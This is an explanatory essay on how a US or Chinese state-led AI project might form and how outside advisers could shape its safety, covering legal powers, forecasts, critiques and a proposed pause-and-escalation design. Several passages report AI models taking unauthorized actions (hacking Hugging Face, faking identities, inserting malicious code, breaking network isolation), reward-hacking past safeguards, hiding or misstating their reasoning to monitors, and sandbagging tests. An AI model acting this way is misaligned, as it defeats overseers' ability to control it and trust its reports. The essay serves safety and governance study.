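# How Outside Advisers Can Shape the Safety of a US or Chinese National AI Project

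## What a national AI project would be, and how likely it is

A national AI project is an effort to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, with the state deciding when training starts and stops and obtaining the finished model. The United States had no such project in December 2026. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable American systems, and the government buys from them, tests some of their products and argues with them about terms. If Washington or Beijing took charge of the work, a practical question would be who outside the project could still affect how safely the state did it.

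The stakes come from the project's goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Developers train a model on very large amounts of data, rather than programming it line by line, and then find out what it does. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend, is therefore a research problem in its own right. A project can put its best people on that problem or leave it to a small team without a veto. A project's "safety character" is how much priority, staff and authority it gives to preventing catastrophe from its own systems, and which technical methods it uses. Those methods include evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a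 system is safe enough for a stated next step, such as a larger training run.

An outside adviser is any person or organization that has no authority over the project but tries to influence those who do. This includes university researchers, think tanks, company staff and foreign experts, as well as scientists whom the project employs but excludes from its decisions.

### Forms a US project could take

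In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports on a workshop that tried to estimate the probability of a state-led American project. The organizers needed a definition precise enough to forecast with, so they set two conditions: the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and it acquires the resulting model, so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit.

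In a national AI project, the government must both have authority over a model's training and acquire the model. If the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and may halt it but never does, and the company alone keeps the model, the project doesn't qualify because the government acquired nothing. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model doesn't qualify either, because the government had no say during training. Formal authority to start and stop training is enough, even if officials don't choose the data or write the code.

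The organizers divided the possibilities into five forms.

- In a consortium, the government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project. It might go as far as centralization, merging the country's leading AI efforts into a single body.
- A single private contractor willingly signs up to develop the system and does the work in its own laboratory from beginning to end.
- A government laboratory does the whole job. Lawrence Livermore, which the Department of Energy owns and a private partner runs, would count as one.
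- A nationalized company begins the work and a government laboratory finishes it. The state might take over the whole firm, the project team, or only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.
- Under legal compulsion, the government forces a company to take the job, and the company carries it out in its own laboratory.

The line between contract and compulsion is less clear than the list suggests. A company that signs under pressure from officials still counts as a contractor. The case falls into the last category only if officials use a legal instrument to force the company into the original contract.

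*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) expects the US government to increase its control over AI step by step, rather than take over the laboratories in a single "Project". The steps would include oversight of laboratories, vetting of staff and customers, security rules, limits on deployment and perhaps shareholdings. A government that mainly wants to keep the technology from China, or to use it for cyber defence, can achieve much of that through regulation and contracts. A full takeover would have to contend with parent companies worth over a trillion dollars each, years of litigation, and an American habit of leaving innovation to private firms. Something similar to what the paper predicted was happening by July 2026, when the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets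 access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Their argument is persuasive for ordinary times but weaker for a crisis. A government convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, or that a company was losing control of its own system, would probably find the money and a legal justification. Soft nationalization could also become a national project without any announcement, if enough separate controls together gave the government authority over training and a copy of the model. Outside advisers would need a different approach to each, because a central project has a head they can try to persuade, while soft nationalization works through many contracts, agencies and rules.

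### What the Defense Production Act permits

The law usually suggested for compelling companies to cooperate is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII lets the government gather information, a power the Biden administration used to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

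Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguished the powers in Title I of the Act by how well established they are. The government routinely uses its priority power to put its orders for existing products ahead of other customers' orders. Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president deems necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have rarely had to rule on its limits.

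Much of the dispute is about whether the Act can make a company produce something it does not already sell. Some federal agencies have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, argues that so large a power should be stated clearly in the text, and that it is not. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies refuse, by default, orders for items they do not supply. On this reading, the government has a strong case for demanding early access to an existing model, a contested case for demanding that model without the seller's usual conditions, and a weak case for demanding a retrained one. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" mentions the development of critical technology. Forced retraining might also raise free-speech objections if courts treat a company's training choices as expression.

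In the legal-compulsion form of a national project, the state would order a company to develop a system that does not yet exist, which is close to the demand that Rozenshtein found hardest to defend. Outright seizure has even less support in the Act. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to nationalize a company would need another legal basis.

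The government can influence a company by threatening to use powers it may not legally have. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that the Pentagon needed only a credible threat, not a court victory. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

Most of the statute's powers are due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap budget bill, moved the date from 30 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. A House bill would renew the Act to 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It cleared committee 41–0 in April, but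 by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The restriction may limit the president less than it appears to, since the president declares national emergencies.

### What the forecasters expected

IAPS held a three-hour online session with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy, whose backgrounds included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. They followed the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each participant wrote down a private estimate with reasons, saw the others' estimates under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, joined a discussion and then revised their estimate. Participants did not have to reach a consensus, and the organizers averaged the final estimates.

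The question concerned a system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams working on AI algorithms progress ten times faster. In principle, judges could test for this by blindly comparing what some teams produce in ten weeks without modern AI with what others produce in one week with the new system. Participants assumed that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated how likely it was that a government-led project had built and acquired it.

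Their average answer was 34%. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a 90% confidence range for what an ideally informed forecaster would answer, and those ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

The consortium took the largest share of the 34%, at 14 percentage points. Participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among rival companies, and some noted that the category was broad. A single contractor got 9 points, a government laboratory 4, nationalization partway through 4 and legal compulsion 3. Several participants said government laboratories are far behind the companies in talent and computing. One objection to nationalization was that officials would probably notice a model's importance only after its training had finished, and another was the risk that staff would resign in protest. The two coercive routes, nationalization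 and legal compulsion, therefore make up only about a fifth of the total. Most of the probability is on arrangements in which a company's own staff could keep doing the work while the state decides whether to stop.

Participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a state-led project, if there were one, and a 54% chance that a civilian department such as Energy would. Those who leaned towards the military cited the likely motive, national security, and the Defense Department's large budget. But one participant warned that military control might shut out foreign nationals, on whom the leading laboratories depend.

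Multiplying the two averages gives

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16,

or about a 16% chance that the first AIR-10 comes from a project under military or intelligence control. The figure is rough. A product of group averages need not equal the average of each person's own product, because people who think a state project likely may also think military control likely. The specialists' averages alone give about 21% and the forecasters' about 11%. Replacing the 34% with the ends of its range moves the result from 5% to 28%. And the whole calculation assumes that the system appears first in the United States by 2035, so the unconditional probability is lower.

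History points higher than the participants did. The organizers had sorted 35 American innovations into five reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the present one in some respect, and counted how many in each class came from a government-led project:

| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects (over 0.1% of US GDP) | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
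| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

A simple statistical model that treats all five classes as equally informative yields 59%, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing such figures, but not by much, and they had reasons for caution. Several of the classes consist of technologies that were costly, risky or useful in war, and governments have usually stepped in to develop these because private funding was lacking. AI is also costly and useful in war, but it has attracted private funding on an enormous scale. One participant observed that government-led projects have become rarer since the Cold War. Four thought that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. The most similar class, past AI developments,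 gives a figure below the group's 34%.

The gap is wider for military control, where a plain average of the classes is 77%. The organizers had not yet calculated that number when the workshop met, so nobody there could respond to it.

The 34% estimate is best read as a careful judgment that a national project is a serious possibility but not the default. It comes from a group of only eleven people. Discussion hardly changed their views, and their first estimates closely predicted their last ones. There is also little evidence that such methods work over a decade or more, as the IAPS report acknowledges.

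Other forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different events. In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12% chance that the first AGI's developers would belong to a nationalized organization. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance of this happening before 2029. The most recent figure is a prediction-market price of 40% for government control before 2030, shown in June 2026 by Octagon AI, a site that analyses such markets. These figures don't establish a rising trend, because government control of any one company, even a lagging one, is a much easier condition to meet than a nationalized organization building the first AGI.

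### From prediction to open debate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea of an American AGI project to a wide audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no state would leave a technology so decisive for its security to start-ups. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Neither the essays nor the recommendation led to a project, and when the IAPS group met, three of its members still cited the political climate as a reason to think nationalization unlikely.

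That reason is somewhat weaker now. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the weeks around the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current path. In an exchange reposted by SoylentNews, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships was asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI, and answered no, saying "We control which models we deploy."

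In June 2026 the debate turned to public ownership of shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and receive votes, board seats and dividends. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. According to Euronews (2026), Altman told Sanders that he accepted the principle but not the 50% rate. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and state power and lead to Chinese-style social control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)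 argued against central management on free-market grounds.

Others want to go further than shares. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that companies founded out of fear of unrestrained corporate AI had given in to the same market incentives. In November, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) made a left-wing case for expropriation, arguing that a dangerous industry was embedding itself in the security state.

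Much of this dispute is about who should profit from AI, and a shareholder does not necessarily decide when a training run stops. Even the senator's 50% falls just short of the majority ownership that IAPS would use to classify a company as a government laboratory, although board seats could give the government real influence over training. Trump also distinguishes between taking stakes and nationalizing. In an interview with TIME published on 1 October, he flatly rejected nationalizing the leading laboratories but said of stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might," according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

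At the end of 2026, US policy still leaves companies to build advanced AI. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research and does not aim to build AGI. In November the administration was planning to name more than two dozen AI firms "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord, to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. Under these commitments, the companies keep control of training decisions and the finished models.

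## Why a state project might neglect safety or lack the people for it

Critics of national AI projects give five reasons to doubt that a government would be a safer developer than a company, even though it doesn't have to sell its AI to anyone. A project founded to win a race may be unable to slow down, and military managers may reward speed. Secrecy may keep out criticism. Safety specialists mostly work elsewhere, and officials may think a system is safe once nobody can steal it. Documents or history support some of these reasons, but others are mostly conjecture.

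### A project founded to beat a rival

A president who merged the country's AI companies would have to justify it, and the obvious justification is that China must not build advanced AI first. According to Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the crucial time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence (systems far beyond human ability), because AI could first cause an existential catastrophe in that period and safety work would be especially valuable. But a project that had won its budget by promising to beat China might find it politically hard to pause then, even with a larger lead than the companies would have had.

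The project's leaders would also struggle to prove how large their lead was. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list several ways the US government could misjudge Chinese models. A developer can deliberately make a model underperform on tests or lock its best abilities behind a password, and no known method can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. An official who wanted six months for safety work would be asking colleagues to rely on an estimate of the lead that nobody could verify.

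A good reply is that a state that wants AI for its own security gains nothing from a system it can't control, so officials who took loss of control seriously would count it as a way of losing the race. On this view, the problem is ignorance, which advisers can help correct. But the reply depends on what officials believe, and a project built around competing with China would tend to attract people who already think China is the larger danger. No government has yet had to choose between pausing an AGI project and keeping its lead, so both arguments rest on incentives rather than precedent.

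### What the Pentagon has written about speed

The IAPS participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a state-led project. Such agencies might promote people for delivering new capabilities on time and give them little credit for preventing a disaster. The best evidence for this worry is a six-page AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

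In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, say how imperfect it could be, or make an exception for more capable systems. He then ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department's seven flagship AI projects deployed their systems, but no measure of alignment. The only benchmark he requested for model behavior was for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

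Other instructions in the memo also favour speed. The newest commercial models must reach military users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth named testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" should be removed. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memo's strategy was the Pentagon's third of its kind in four years, so the Pentagon wanted to accelerate before the current administration took office.

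The memo is limited evidence about a national AI project, because it covers adopting commercial models and the Pentagon isn't building AGI. An official could tolerate imperfect alignment in an office assistant but not in a system that might escape its developers. Still, a department that might run the project has stated a general preference for speed in writing and has decided to measure speed but not alignment. Its staff will notice that their superiors ask about speed every month.

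The government has also slowed AI down. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that officials wanted to review new models before their public release, and that OpenAI would at first give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. State control therefore doesn't always lead to haste. But a government can more easily restrict what a company sells to the public than what its own military uses.

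### Secrecy and outside criticism

During the Cold War, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and later a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders feared they were falling behind on biological weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names secrecy as a key cause of these panics, which encouraged both sides to arm faster. When few people can see an estimate, those able to correct it may not be among them. A secret AI project could similarly misjudge China's progress or a safety case for its own next training run.

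Outsiders have recently been useful critics of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, two independent testing organizations published their own analyses of what had gone wrong (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). In some, a model tried to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into an open-source project. A classified project could prevent outsiders from doing such work or publishing it.

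The British institute, however, is part of a government. A state can employ critics who don't report to the project's managers and give those critics the clearances they need. Belfield suggests a culture of internal debate, like that of the think tank RAND in the 1950s, with strong whistleblower protections and robust oversight by Congress and the courts. These remedies depend on the project's leaders, who would have to let the critics in and could later ignore them. The Cold War cases are good evidence that secrecy can distort a state's view of its rival, but weaker evidence that it harms technical safety work, where a small cleared team may be able to check the important results.

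### Where the safety researchers work

Alignment researchers mostly work for AI companies and for non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. A state project would have to recruit them, and Belfield describes security conditions that could make this difficult. Many government facilities require citizenship, and some require birth in the country. Vetting can cover a person's finances, drug use and sexual preferences. Staff may need approval to attend a conference abroad, and many work without their phones in cramped, windowless rooms that can get hot. Belfield expects conditions like these to severely damage recruitment, retention and the pace of research. This is a sensible guess, but he offers no recruitment figures to support it.

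The staffing problem would be much smaller in a consortium or under a single contractor, the two forms that the IAPS participants thought most likely, because the companies' researchers would already be in their jobs and the state would only have to keep them. It could still lose foreign nationals if it required citizenship, and anyone who objected to the project's purpose.

In his memo, Hegseth is more optimistic about recruitment and expects the department's speed to attract the best American talent. He also ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers. This may work for engineers who want to see their systems in use. But people who come for the speed are unlikely to ask for a delay, so a project could fill every post and still be short of safety researchers. The British and American AI institutes have had to recruit such researchers into government, so their experience is the closest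 thing to a test of whether a state project could do the same.

### Safety as protection against theft and misuse

Belfield distinguishes a secure project from a safe one. A secure project has enough physical, personnel and computer protection to keep its model away from people who might misuse it. A safe project doesn't deploy a model until rigorous testing has shown that it is aligned and won't cause a catastrophic accident. Defence and intelligence officials spend their careers guarding against theft, sabotage and hostile use, so they may think of these threats when somebody mentions AI safety.

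The voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether a state project might neglect safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' alignment and capabilities during both training and deployment. So the White House was willing to sign a text that covers alignment. But the specific threats in the text are cyber, biological and chemical. The signatories set no penalties and left open who would choose the auditors and what standards those auditors would apply.

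Good security can also prevent some loss of control. Barnett and Scher treat a misaligned AI system as an insider threat, which a project could guard against much as it would a disloyal employee. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. The company now requires its frontier models to be trained in isolation from the internet. A defence laboratory might well have insisted on that from the start. However, isolation can't reveal whether a model has learned the wrong aims, and a project that relied on it alone might find out only after connecting the model to something important.

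### The case for a single state project

Supporters of centralization can accept much of this and still prefer a state project, because companies also have bad incentives. Each company that slows down gives the others an advantage. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. That month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it still planned a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers. A single national project would have no domestic competitor that could take advantage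 of a delay.

A state project also wouldn't need revenue. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. Belfield points out that companies answer to shareholders, may run short of cash, and suffer only part of the harm their accidents cause. A government bears more of that harm because the victims are its citizens.

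Governments are better at protecting secrets as well. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably stop cybercriminals and disloyal employees but not a capable foreign state. Reaching the top levels would probably require help from intelligence agencies. It might also involve excluding non-citizens from some jobs, which an American company generally can't do unless the government requires it.

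Finally, one project is easier to stop than several. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project and want an international halt to frontier AI, but they think centralization might simplify a later halt because fewer developers would have to coordinate. They also think a project that decided its own strategy was too dangerous could turn to designing the technology to enforce a halt. This is probably the best safety argument for centralization, but it requires a leader willing to order a halt, and a project founded to beat China might not have one.

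### One Western project or several

Merging all the leading Western projects into one would end competition between companies, but Forethought suggests that the gain might be small. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Rivalry also has some benefits, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

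The pressure to race China depends largely on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can spend time on safety, so speeding up now could let it slow down later. Suppose American companies working separately would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. If pooling the companies' computing power brought the American date forward to month 30, the lead would grow from six months to twelve, and the project could spend much of the extra time on safety. But if China responded by merging its own companies and reached AGI in month 33, the lead would be only three months, and both countries would have less time to prepare.

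The merger might not speed up American work, because bureaucracy could slow it and the loss of competing ideas could reduce innovation. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Forethought reaches no firm conclusion about how the merger would affect the race with China overall.

Forethought is also uncertain whether centralization would better protect the models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks earlier. Forethought thinks centralization is more likely to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

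Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any company has now, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell advanced AI to everyone else, so the gap between the project and the rest of the world would widen. It would also grow closer to the government, if only because a president has limited attention and can follow one project more closely than five. A small group could then find it easier to attempt a coup, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them.

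A careful design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests, for instance, that the central project do only safety testing and the first stage of training, and share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a government could abandon this arrangement once the project had become powerful, whereas a company competing for customers has to keep selling. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, although it calls the question very unclear.

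That guess depends on how likely misalignment is to end in disaster. Forethought's writers put the probability below 10%, and accept that if it were higher, the danger of an AI takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Barnett and Scher are much more pessimistic and expect loss of control by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon, yet they also reject a national project. They rate the risk of loss of control as high both under a national project and in a world of lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high.

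### An allied partnership and open investment

Belfield proposes a third kind of developer, a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. He compares it with the programme behind the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid part of the cost and received some access while Washington kept control. He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties:

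| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical to set up | Private | National | Allied |
| Protected against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe from catastrophic accidents | Allied | National | Private |
| Widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Free of harmful racing | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to provoke war | Allied | Private | National |
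| Hard for its owner to abuse | Allied | Private | National |

The rankings are Belfield's judgments, and the properties aren't equally important, so counting first places would be a mistake. He ranks a national project ahead of private companies on safety, but last on the three properties related to conflict and abuse.

The allied project ranks first on safety for two reasons. Combining the Netherlands' and East Asia's chip industries with American companies would give it a clear lead, and so time to test its systems properly. The partners would also have to show each other evidence about a planned training run, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret. Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid its funding from the Cabinet and the vice-president. Washington would still make the final decisions, though, and the allies would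 influence it mainly by threatening to leave. Belfield doubts they could easily use this threat, since the East Asian members rely on the United States for defence against China.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather keep AGI in companies. Under his 2025 proposal for "open global investment", people and governments worldwide, including rivals such as China, could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government would regulate the companies and could shut down development, but would promise not to expropriate them. Rivals with a share of the profits and some votes might feel less need to race, and influential shareholders would have a personal interest in defending the arrangement. Bostrom argues this would also spread ownership more widely than US nationalization, since Americans are only about 4.2% of the world's population.

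The proposal is attractive partly because it needs few new institutions, and Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq. But it does little by itself to make an AI system safe. If several companies compete, they still have an incentive to hurry, and if governments want to restrict military uses of AGI, foreign shareholders' votes may have little influence. China might then build its own system anyway, as Bostrom acknowledges. Safety would depend mostly on how well the host government regulated, and a critic of state projects doubts that it would regulate well.

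### The companies as the real alternative

Any judgment of a state project has to compare it with what private companies are doing now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made public safely, and that in internal tests these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

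Mills's sources described two technical problems. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy whoever was checking. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems. Others want the companies to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

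The sources were anonymous, and the report refers to "many employees" without giving a number, so it can't establish how common these fears are. It does show that people with direct knowledge had serious doubts, and that several of them feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies' replies were consistent with much of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still to come, that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

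Both companies have stopped some work without an order from the state. After its agents took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Mills and Sabin. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack, before stopping again in September. But these pauses were short, and by September Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry, which no single company can provide. A government could provide it by regulating the companies or taking them over.

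The public knows about these problems because employees talked to a reporter and the companies published accounts of their own incidents. In a classified project, an employee who talked to a reporter might face prosecution. Outside advisers might therefore never hear about similar failures, which would make it hard for them to propose remedies.

### How much of this is established

No country is known to have run a national AI project of this kind, so nobody has observed any of the five mechanisms inside one. The evidence for military haste and the effects of secrecy comes from related activities. For haste it is the buying of commercial software, and for secrecy it is the estimating of Soviet weapons. There are only hints that a state project would confuse safety with security, and the 2026 accord is partly evidence against it. The claims that a race would make a pause politically impossible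 and that researchers would stay away are predictions based on incentives. The benefits of centralization are also predictions, except for better security, which governments already practise.

It is harder still to show that a state would do worse than the companies. Comparing the companies' actual failures in 2026 with a state project's hypothetical ones makes the companies look worse than they may be. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of a single project is much larger than the average difference between one project and several. A project with independent critics and a safety team that could stop a training run might be safer than today's companies, but one that followed Hegseth's memo to the letter probably would not be. If Forethought is right, even people who would prefer that a state project never existed have reason to influence its design.

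## A safety design written in advance for a US project

One way to influence a national AI project is to write its rules before it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) did this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for a project in which the US government has taken direct control of the country's AGI development. She was a research fellow, not an official, and drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer worked from prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. She doesn't attribute proposals to particular experts, so readers can't tell how much support each proposal had. She also takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise.

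Hastings-Woodhouse promises four high-level priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, for instance by tracking whether its methods for reducing deception still work on larger models. It should keep the option of abandoning a rapid push for AGI if the evidence suggests that nobody can build it safely in time. Its leaders should also plan from the start for what happens after the project succeeds, including how the United States could use a decisive advantage without violence or provoking retaliation. She concedes that this last task may be impossible.

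Most of her seven safety features protect the option to stop, either by getting warnings to people who can act on them or by preparing for the consequences of a halt.

### Reports, warnings and dissent

Technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous capability, so the design starts with "information escalation", the rules for passing bad news upwards. Staff would report to the project's Board, named officials in the executive branch, and two internal teams responsible for audit and risk monitoring. They would report at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list written in advance. They would also report after each set increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse took this trigger from the companies' safety frameworks, which called for new tests after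 every doubling at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. She would set the thresholds for reporting a capability well below those for pausing, so that leaders had time to think.

Urgent warnings would go through a system modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it, and an automated system delivered it to all recipients at once, ahead of other traffic. The NSA could run a similar system for the AI project, but the government would have to let contractors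 use it as well as its own employees.

For disagreements that aren't emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants. An NRC employee who objects to a technical decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal its finding. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. This procedure has to resolve the objection, unlike many government dissent channels, which only inform leaders of it.

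Anyone using these channels would need legal protection, and existing law is unclear. The federal Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether whistleblower statutes cover dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an AI researcher may have strong grounds for worry without being able to specify the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

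### Who could stop a training run

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a run. They would tell a single point of contact, a senior colleague on rotation, who would stop the run. While on duty, this person would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the Board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Since the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, that order would go through the same point of contact.

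The main precedent is Toyota's production line, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. Airlines train junior crew members to speak up, and construction firms let workers refuse dangerous tasks. These are company practices more than legal rights. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court protected individual workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but it gave nobody the right to shut down an operation.

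A saboteur could abuse the power to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, and the audit or risk team would quickly review the request. She prefers the immediate halt because nobody can rule out a loss of control that unfolds within hours. To limit sabotage, she would require senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

The project would also stop by default before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before anyone gives it access to more data, systems or computing power. At each of these checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the Board, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. The precedent is again the NRC, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

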